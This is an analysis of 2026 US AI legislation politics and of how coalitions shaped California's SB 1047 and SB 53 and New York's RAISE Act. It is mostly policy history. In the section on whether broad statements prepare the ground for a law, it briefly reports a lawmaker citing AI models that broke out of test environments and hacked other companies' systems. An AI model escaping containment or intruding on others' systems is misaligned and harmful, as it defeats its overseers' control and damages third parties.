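The groups that stopped the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws only had to agree that Congress should delete one section. Anyone who writes a federal AI law has to settle which risks it covers, how the government enforces it, whether it overrides state laws and what it does about China. A supporter can abandon the bill over any one of those answers, even if they like all the others.

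### Four groups and four provisions

Suppose four groups all want Congress to act, and none can accept the status quo, in which there are no binding federal rules and each state writes its own. Each group refuses to compromise on two of the four provisions and would accept either answer on the other two. The groups are invented, but versions of all these demands came up in 2026.

| | Risks covered | Enforcement | State laws | China |
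|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety campaign | Either | Government approval before release | Either | A treaty to pause development |
| Parents' group | Harm to children as well as catastrophes | Either | A floor | Either |
| AI developer | Either | Published plans and fines | A ceiling | Either |
| Security hawk | Catastrophes only | Either | Either | No chips or technology for China |

At least half the groups that demanded action will oppose any bill the sponsors write, even though only two groups care about each provision. Two options on each of four provisions give 16 possible bills. Two of these bills suit two groups each, 12 suit only one group, and two suit none.

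Even if the hawk agrees to cover children, no bill is acceptable to three groups. If the hawk and the safety campaign also agree to leave China out, three groups can support a bill with government approval and a floor for state laws, and only the developer opposes it. The example exaggerates the difficulty, because real groups can trade demands and a bill needs votes in Congress rather than the consent of every lobbyist. Still, a long list of people calling for AI rules could contain no majority for any particular rule.

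### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute issued the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of 33 principles. They include keeping humans in charge of AI, preserving people's agency and liberty, and holding AI companies accountable, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Its supporters include the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

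A union worried about software that fires people and a church worried about machines that imitate people could both accept those principles. They can agree on accountability and still disagree about whether a company should need a licence, pay fines or face lawsuits. This makes it easier to recruit signatories, but legislators have to settle such questions to write a bill.

### The June draft

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had to choose specific rules when they wrote the Great American AI Act. They and four colleagues, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, released it as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and violations could have cost them up to $1 million a day, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.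 The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) also lists outside audits and whistleblower protections. The draft was broader than the state laws in one respect. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the deaths or damage that made a risk catastrophic did not have to come from a single incident.

In return, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for a period of three years, though states could still have regulated how those models were used. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, so safety groups would have had to trust a federal replacement for the state laws they had campaigned for. The draft would also have overridden AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, which copyright holders had campaigned for.

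Several safety groups liked the federal rules but still opposed the draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its focus on catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its preemption.

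Other opponents had little interest in frontier safety. On 18 June more than 130 groups asked congressional leaders to reject the draft, in a letter described in Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). The signers included SEIU, Common Cause, Public Citizen, the Center for Biological Diversity and the Young People's Alliance. The groups argued that states had passed few regulatory bills and had deliberately kept them consistent, so Congress would be freezing state action to prevent a patchwork that didn't exist. This is fair for the frontier bills but less true of the chatbot bills.

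Demand Progress, which organised the letter, also overstated what the draft covered. Its adviser Colin McGlynn warned about chatbots that flirt with children, deepfake pornography and automated decisions about jobs. These mostly concern how companies and people use AI, which the draft left to the states. However, use is hard to separate from development. A ban on sexual conversations with children might force a company to train its model differently, and the company could then argue that the state was regulating development. Public Citizen, quoted in Gizmodo, objected instead that the draft took away state tools while relying on federal testing that did not yet exist.

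The opponents of the June draft could work together without deciding whether they wanted a better bill or no bill. Once the sponsors offered to rewrite it, each group had to choose. Trahan was already open to changes on 9 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act of July

After seven weeks of revision, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the parts on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. They narrowed its preemption of state law to the catastrophic risks the bill covered. States would keep their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. The bill would preempt new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation.

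The Blackburn–Cruz compromise of 2025 was also meant to protect other groups' state laws while leaving frontier laws exposed. This time, frontier-safety groups would get a federal law in exchange.

The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft because its preemption clause reached too far, but backed the bill after the clause was narrowed, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. That press release comes from the bill's sponsor, but the order of events is good evidence that the clause had been the group's main objection.

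Another press release, *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes supporters who back the bill for quite different reasons. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation liked it for being "light-touch" and creating one coherent federal standard. The conservative Alliance for a Better Future praised its emergency powers and independent oversight. Andrew Freedman of Fathom welcomed the market it would create for independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license to check developers' work.

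The people quoted in the press release are at best a loose coalition, and several of them wanted more changes. Nathan Calvin of Encode found the bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft but said important issues remained. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. ARI, which is not quoted in the release, headlined its own assessment *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The release also quotes no union or copyright holder. The sponsors had given such groups less reason to fight the bill but no particular reason to campaign for it.

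LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

### Smaller and more radical bills

Some members avoided most of these disagreements by asking for much less. In July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would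 need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

A bill with one main provision gives allies less to argue about. But it offers nothing to a parents' group or a union, and safety groups might worry that Congress would pass it and consider the job done.

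Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, took the opposite approach and announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The Senate was still in recess at the time (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

### The Senate talks of September

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had publicly raised concerns on X. When she joined Blackburn against the moratorium in 2025, they only had to agree to remove a section,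 but now she had to decide whether a particular set of rules was good enough.

Democrats also had reason to hesitate because by October they looked likely to win both chambers. A compromise with the Republican majority might be worse than what they could write themselves in January. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, found that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through a bill of their choosing between the election and the new Congress. One possibility was a reported bill from John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but a deal on it seemed a long way off.

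Preemption also divided Republicans. Trump administration officials wanted it, but Chip Roy, a Republican congressman from Texas, rejected it outright, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The White House could not count on Republicans to vote for a deal that gave Democrats safety rules in exchange for preemption.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

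On 15 September the Future of Life Institute brought Sanders and Steve Bannon to the same stage in Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly, which drew nearly every type of unusual ally. NPR reported that the event also attracted religious leaders, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

Sanders said that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative, and Bannon attacked the industry's "oligarchs" in terms that Sanders could have used. But they disagreed about China, Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party, denying it chips and access to American technology.

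The two policies can be compatible. During the Cold War, the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating arms treaties with it. Chip controls could give American negotiators something to trade. The order is harder to agree on, because Bannon wanted the quarantine before domestic regulation. A bill that dealt only with American developers would not have met his main demand. Supporters of a treaty may also oppose a total break with China if it makes Beijing less willing to talk.

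Opponents of regulation could argue against both men by citing competition with China. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that rushing to regulate would mean losing the race to China, and that companies should police safety themselves. As Speaker, he could keep a bill from reaching a vote, so his position mattered more than anything said on the stage.

### Three proposals in December

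By early December three comprehensive frontier bills were competing for support. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in how much control the government would have.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
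|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan (D) | Adam Schiff (D) | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Stage | First introduced in July, revised in November | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who checks models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Rules before release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Binding federal standards |
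| What sets it apart | New category of catastrophic risk from self-improving AI | Licensing of advanced models | Liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on the growth of capabilities |
| Stronger state laws | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Under it, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep humans overseeing their work. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. But most of these powers would not take effect for 18 months. Third Way, a think tank that favours mandatory vetting, says CAISI's $15 million budget is already too small for it to assess models systematically.

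MONITOR's licensing system would be less of a change than it sounds, because the government was already exercising some control over model releases. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited a launch in the summer of 2026 at the government's request and released the model widely only after the administration approved. The White House had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A law would at least specify what a company has to do to get approval. Third Way also criticizes the existing arrangement, calling it ad hoc.

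### Who supports and opposes the three bills?

The best evidence is for the FRONTIER Act, mostly for its July version. The November revision could change who supports the bill, so endorsements of the July text can't be assumed to carry over. Encode and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute had reservations about the July text, though the institute's concern about losing state laws too early should now matter less. Hammond had praised a single federal standard, which the revision does not provide because it sets a floor that states can exceed. Scott Peters, one of the Democratic sponsors in July, had also argued for uniform standards (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

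MONITOR and the SAFE AI draft were only days old, and Hashim and colleagues name no outside organisation for or against either. Schiff had been moving towards such a bill for months. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies.

MONITOR also comes close to the government approval that more than 60 Trump supporters requested in May. But Schiff led the prosecution in Trump's first impeachment trial, so these supporters may find his bill awkward to endorse. The SAFE AI Act would be easier for them to endorse, since Maloy is a Republican from Utah and the government would do the testing.

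The developers' position is less clear. Schiff wrote in September that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", but they might not accept any of these three texts. Anthropic had circulated its own draft. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### Why does none of them override stronger state laws?

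Trahan's own proposals changed the most. Her June draft would have overridden a wide range of state laws on AI development, and her July bill a narrower set. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 20 November that her latest version was a federal floor. Opposition from safety and consumer groups explains the July change well. Public Knowledge had objected to the breadth of the June clause, and the sponsors narrowed it.

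The election probably had more to do with the second. Trahan outlined the new version about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers. Obernolte, her Republican partner, has not formally signed on to it, although she says they are still talking. Preemption may have been part of what Democrats offered for his support, and they had less need to offer it once they expected to control the House.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah, and still sets a floor that states can exceed. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says that the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", and Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling". The White House had opposed one such safeguard, Utah's HB 286, earlier that year. Maloy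 and Jacobs, a California Democrat, could agree on a floor because both come from states that want to write their own rules.

States had also given Congress more to override. On 18 November, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom proposed giving California the power to limit self-improving AI and order emergency shutdowns. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to work with the legislature on the report's recommendations starting in January. Proposing a federal ceiling at that point would have meant asking California to give up rules that might be stronger than the federal ones.

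In the example of the four groups, a federal floor leaves out the AI developer. Developers can more easily do without a new federal law if state laws are weak, so their opposition may depend partly on what California does next.

### Do broad statements prepare the ground for a law?

Supporters of the Declaration and the Assembly could reply that this asks too much of them. People who have never worked together need an easy first agreement before they can negotiate a hard one. A public statement makes it safer for a politician to take up a subject, and gives campaigners something to quote if that politician later hesitates. Hashim and colleagues think something like this happened in 2026, when vague calls to "do something about AI" turned into detailed bills within a few months.

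One statement did lead to a bill. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Rep. Whitesides's office describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response. The bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems are doing AI research and let federal evaluators request companies' internal figures on it. But the employees' statement was much more specific than a call for human control, and its signatories knew the subject from their own work, so this case is better evidence that narrow statements can lead to bills than that broad ones can.

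Agreement on some basic rules was also growing without a federal law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reported signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. All the main state frontier laws follow this model, which legislators could copy from one another.

Events probably mattered more than any statement. When Jacobs introduced the SAFE AI outline, she cited models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Bullock traced a change in the Trump administration's attitude to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. These incidents would have put pressure on Congress even without the statements, which may have helped by giving members evidence that voters in both parties would welcome a response.

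Broad statements are therefore reasonable as long as organisers treat them as a starting point. Sanders and Bannon showed that opposition to AI companies crosses party lines. Neither the Declaration nor the Assembly settled who should approve a model, and the sponsors of the December bills gave three different answers.

### What the midterms changed

In November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). When they take control in January 2027, they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor, so Johnson will no longer be able to keep a frontier AI bill from a vote. They will also be able to stop a preemption bill in either chamber without Republican help.

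Passing a law is still much harder than blocking one. Even if all 56 Democratic senators vote together, they need four Republicans to end debate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every seat is filled and everyone votes, which would leave Democrats up to 31 representatives and 11 senators short. In the Senate, 41 of the 44 Republicans can block a bill even if their reasons differ.

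The Democrats are also divided. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), one party insider says, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." The paper describes progressives who want moratoriums and worker protections, and business-friendly members who prefer milder versions of the same ideas. Others want to start with disclosure rules that California and New York already have, or with rules on addictive features aimed at children. Another group has adopted the demands of AI safety organisations, such as independent audits and chip controls.

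A large majority can make these divisions worse, because each faction has less reason to accept another's bill when it hopes to pass its own. The need for Republican votes in the Senate could force the factions to agree on one text. Those Republicans may ask for preemption in return, although Maloy's support for a floor suggests that some could accept a bill without it.

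## How did the makeup of coalitions change what the bills say?

Coalition partners often want to add something to a bill, and opponents want to remove something. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are useful examples of the results because staff analyses of successive drafts and several of the letters about the bills are public.

### How to tell who changed a provision

We can reasonably credit a group with a provision if the group asked for it before it appeared, the text matches the request, and no other explanation fits as well. Specific requests are better evidence than general ones. Many groups asked for transparency, so a disclosure rule is weak evidence of any one group's influence. If one company asks for a 15-day deadline and a later draft includes it, the evidence is much stronger.

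Even a close match can mislead, because a legislator may have already wanted the change. Drafters also anticipate objections. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Scott Wiener didn't need a letter to know that Newsom might reject another bill with the same liability rules. The test misses this kind of influence, so it probably understates what powerful opponents achieve.

### Anthropic's requests in 2024

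On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) sent the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee a letter headed "support if amended", requesting more than a dozen changes to SB 1047. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state sue a developer over an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred.

Anthropic wanted each developer to publish a safety plan and decide what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state would be able to act only against a developer that had no plan, ignored its plan, lied about it or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that no court would blame a laptop maker for an attack planned on its laptop, but that developers can train AI systems to refuse to help.

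Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The table shows what happened to some of Anthropic's requests in both bills.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division, a proposed state regulator | Granted, but an existing agency took over its main powers | No new regulator |
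| Courts to consider a developer's safety plan when judging whether it took reasonable care | Granted | No new liability for harm |
| No rule requiring uniform prices for models and computing power | Granted | No such rule |
| No identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused | No such checks |
| Public safety plans, with redactions | Granted, but the attorney general could see the full text | Public plans, with no state right to see the redacted parts |
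| 15 days to report a safety incident, up from 72 hours | Refused | 15 days |
| No whistleblower rules for contractors | Mostly refused | Employees only |

The timing of the amendments is consistent with industry influence, and some of them closely match what companies had requested. Anthropic had asked that further training of someone else's model create duties only if it cost more than $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The amended bill set the threshold at $10 million. Wiener said that he had addressed "core concerns from industry leaders", according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

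But Anthropic wasn't the only company asking for changes. Calvin wrote that start-ups and larger companies had both complained about the pricing rule, and he presented the $10 million threshold as protection for developers of open-source models. Anthropic deserves some of the credit for these amendments, and probably much of it, because it was offering support in return.

The changes did not get Wiener a firm endorsement from Anthropic or win over the bill's opponents in Congress. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was not certain. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the changes but wrote that "substantial problems" remained.

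By the end of August, the amendments had also removed the pricing rule, which another existing sponsor, Economic Security California Action, had supported. In April, the group had defended the rule as a way to help start-ups compete with larger companies, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024).

### What SB 53 left out

Wiener's second bill asked much less of developers.

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as passed |
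|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Those training models with over 10²⁶ operations; the main duties also require annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety duties | Safeguards and a means of shutdown before training; no release if the risk was unreasonable | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model |
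| Independent audits | Required | Not required |
| Liability for harm | Clarified the duty to take reasonable care | Nothing new |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
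| Public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |

SB 1047's maximum penalties would have risen with the cost of training a model, and would have been about $10 million and $30 million for one that cost $100 million. SB 53's maximum is fixed. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* calculated that the fine for an event that killed 50 people would be $20,000 per life.

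SB 53 was considerably stricter in the summer of 2025 than when it passed. In its analysis for the 11 September hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The changes included dropping independent audits, removing contractors from the whistleblower protections and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

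Committee staff follow negotiations closely, so this is good evidence that opponents as a group got the bill narrowed. But the staff did not link any of the 13 changes to a particular opponent, and the phrase fits some of the changes better than others.

The lower penalty fits well, because the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still called $1 million excessive in September and can hardly have accepted $10 million. They probably also won a smaller change that isn't among the 13. In a letter of 12 July, they complained that a company might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. The September text keeps that deadline but lets developers file an amended report later.

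The letter from the same three associations is evidence against crediting them with the higher revenue threshold. They wanted the rules to depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and raising the threshold moved the bill further from that position. Start-ups or other opponents may have wanted the change.

Another of the 13 changes narrowed the requirement to report stolen models. The July version covered any theft of a model's weights, but the final version requires a report only if the theft leads to injury or death. The Future of Life Institute supported SB 53 but could not stop this change. Alexandra Tsalidis of the institute told the San Francisco Public Press that such a theft should be "a huge, huge red flag" in itself.

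Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener had talked to TechNet, and Anthropic had given technical assistance. When the newspaper asked who had made individual edits, the senator's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions".

### Anthropic and SB 53

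Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the main amendments. It gave the same reasons as in its letter of support, chiefly that the bill relied on disclosure rather than technical mandates. KQED's *Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* described Anthropic as the first large AI company to back the bill.

It is hard to tell whose request led to the removal of contractors, because Anthropic had asked for the same change in 2024, arguing that the rules could cover everyone from data labellers to food vendors. The committee listed the change as a response to opponents' concerns, but a supporter may have wanted it just as much. The Chamber of Commerce and its partners went further and asked for no special whistleblower law for the AI industry.

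The evidence that Anthropic influenced the 15-day deadline is stronger. Anthropic had asked for 15 days a year earlier, and SB 53 already included that deadline in July 2025, before the September cuts. Wiener's drafters could instead have taken the number from the European Union's AI Act, which generally gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident.

Other parts of SB 53 were not what Anthropic had asked for. In 2024 it called shared liability the core of its proposal and warned Newsom that disclosure alone might let companies publish very weak plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 makes companies follow their own plans but creates no new liability for harm, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Anthropic also said in its endorsement that developers should have to describe their tests in more detail and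 that regulators should be able to update the rules. The September amendments had simplified the disclosures and removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer, so Anthropic was probably not behind those two changes.

### Independent audits

Audits are the clearest case of an AI safety organisation getting a new duty into one of these bills. In the spring of 2024, SB 1047 required outside audits only "as appropriate". The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, wrote that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It suggested either state audits or compulsory audits by outside firms certified by the Frontier Model Division.

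Senate staff quoted the suggestion in April and agreed that such audits might be critical. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed mandatory audits from 2028 by auditors the division had accredited. The timing, and wording very close to the institute's second option, suggest that the institute influenced the proposal. But it shares the credit, because the bill already had the division accredit outside assessors and staff in both houses wanted stronger oversight.

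The institute also wanted the bill to cover cyberattacks that caused less than $500 million in damage and to limit private donations to the state's planned computing cluster, but the June version did neither.

Audits returned in July 2025, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed that SB 53 require them annually from 2030, citing advice from the governor's expert working group. The amendments of 5 September removed this requirement. The final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, and a developer could comply by saying that it uses none.

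### CalCompute and the labour seats

CalCompute is a planned public computing cluster for researchers and others who can't afford the computing power that large companies have. Anonymous people in the SB 1047 campaign told Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, that the idea came from Economic Security California Action. They said "someone made some kind of deal" to put the group's proposal and the safety organisations' proposals into one bill.

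The public record supports the campaigners' account, which is weaker evidence on its own because they are anonymous. Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and CalCompute, the public computing cluster, was in SB 1047 by March 2024. When Newsom signed SB 53, the group's director called the cluster a "public option for computing power" (Economic Security California Action, *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53*, 2025). The safety duties alone would have given the group much less of what it wanted.

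The CalCompute computing cluster survived every round of cuts, probably because it burdened no company. Even Chamber of Progress, which called SB 1047's catastrophic risks imaginary, praised it. The August 2024 amendments moved the cluster to the University of California, which later appeared among SB 53's supporters. SB 53 doesn't fund the cluster, but if the Legislature does, a 14-member consortium will design it and report by 1 January 2027.

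Three of the consortium's 14 seats go to representatives of labour organisations, whom the Assembly Speaker appoints. The April and June 2024 versions of SB 1047 had no such seats and left the planning to consultants from laboratories, universities and the private sector. SB 53 had them by July 2025. The consortium must also recommend how CalCompute can give priority to the state's existing public workforce. That clause suits SEIU, one of the bill's union supporters, which represents many public employees in California.

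Unions seem the most likely source of these provisions, but no public letter contains a request for them, and legislators close to labour could have added them unprompted. Unions did not originally support the bill in exchange for the seats, since the iron workers' district council was backing SB 1047 in April 2024 and SEIU California in June, before labour had any seats. The provisions give unions a voice in planning a computer cluster but no say over how employers use AI.

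### How the RAISE Act came to resemble SB 53

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it, and its outside supporters included parents' groups and critics of the technology industry. Governor Hochul then proposed replacing the text with a near copy of California's SB 53, according to City & State New York (2025). The two sides seemed deadlocked before they agreed to use the California law as a base and strengthen it in a few places.

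| | RAISE, June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size test for the main duties | $100 million spent on computing power | $500 million in annual revenue | $500 million in annual revenue |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
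| State body | Attorney general and homeland security division, with access to most redacted material | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the two laws as largely identical in scope.

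More than 150 parents had asked Hochul to sign the bill without changes, so its outside supporters lost on the main point. Legislators were mostly responsible for what remained of the original, including the 72-hour deadline, which was in the bill they had passed. Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million penalty, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), so the $3 million fine for later violations looks like a concession to the legislators.

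California's opponents also affected the New York law indirectly. The amendments of 5 September added the $500 million threshold to SB 53, and Hochul copied it into her text for New York. Companies lobbied in New York too, and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* connects the changes to their pressure. But Hochul had her own reason for copying California. She said the two states had created "a unified benchmark" while the federal government lagged behind. Matching laws also weaken the complaint about a patchwork of state rules.

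### Newsom's veto and the expert report

This account may give coalitions too much credit, because SB 53 may mainly reflect what Newsom was willing to sign. He had vetoed SB 1047, could veto its successor, and had asked a group of experts for advice that Wiener then used.

The timing supports this explanation. The working group published its final report on 17 June 2025, and Wiener amended SB 53 on 8 July. The bill's subject line in July was still "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", which suggests that the safety plans were added later. Several provisions also match the experts' advice closely. The experts recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily, and SB 53 accepts reports from both developers and the public. They also suggested protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law, and the bill protects them.

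Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 explain less of what changed in SB 53. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Wiener did not act on that complaint in SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and applies its main duties only to developers with high revenue.

The advice of Newsom's expert working group doesn't explain the September cuts either. The group had stressed independent evaluation and cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, but the amendments removed audits and raised a size threshold. Someone else's wishes must have mattered more, possibly those of industry or of the governor's office, which took part in the talks.

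The idea of publishing safety plans also predates the working group. Leading developers had adopted such plans voluntarily, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish theirs. After its August 2024 amendments, SB 1047 required developers to publish them. New York's legislature passed a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports in the same month that the working group released its final report. The working group made it easier for Newsom to sign a disclosure law, but California might well have written one without it.

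The governor was also not entirely separate from the coalitions. If opponents persuaded Newsom to veto SB 1047, they share responsibility for how narrow SB 53 was from the start. The anonymous campaigners in Astral Codex Ten blamed the veto on investors who had supported him politically. That is plausible, but the campaigners were on the losing side and had no direct evidence of his reasons.

### Who gets the credit?

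| Provision | Most likely source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CalCompute in both California bills | Economic Security California Action, an ally | High |
| Compulsory audits in SB 1047 | The Future of Life Institute, an ally, together with committee staff | Medium |
| Labour seats in SB 53 | Unions | Low |
| The August 2024 concessions in SB 1047 | Anthropic and other companies | High for companies as a group, medium for Anthropic |
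| The 15-day deadline in SB 53 | Anthropic | Medium |
| Lower fines, no audits and narrower incident reports in SB 53 | Opponents | High for opponents as a group, low for any one of them |
| No cover for contractors in SB 53 | Opponents, Anthropic or both | Low |
| Published safety plans in SB 53 | No single group; the sponsors, Anthropic and the working group all wanted them | High |
| SB 53's wording in the final RAISE Act | Governor Hochul | High |

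Another change in SB 53 probably came from a legislator. Until September, the bill defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, told Wiener at a hearing that a hundred "seems like a lot", and the amendments of 5 September lowered the threshold to 50. It was one of the few changes that month that made the bill stricter.

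Children's groups had no visible effect on the text of SB 53, and performers had none on the text of SB 1047, although both groups may have helped persuade legislators or the governor. But in Utah, child-safety groups helped shape HB 286 before it was introduced, and the bill included a full child protection plan.

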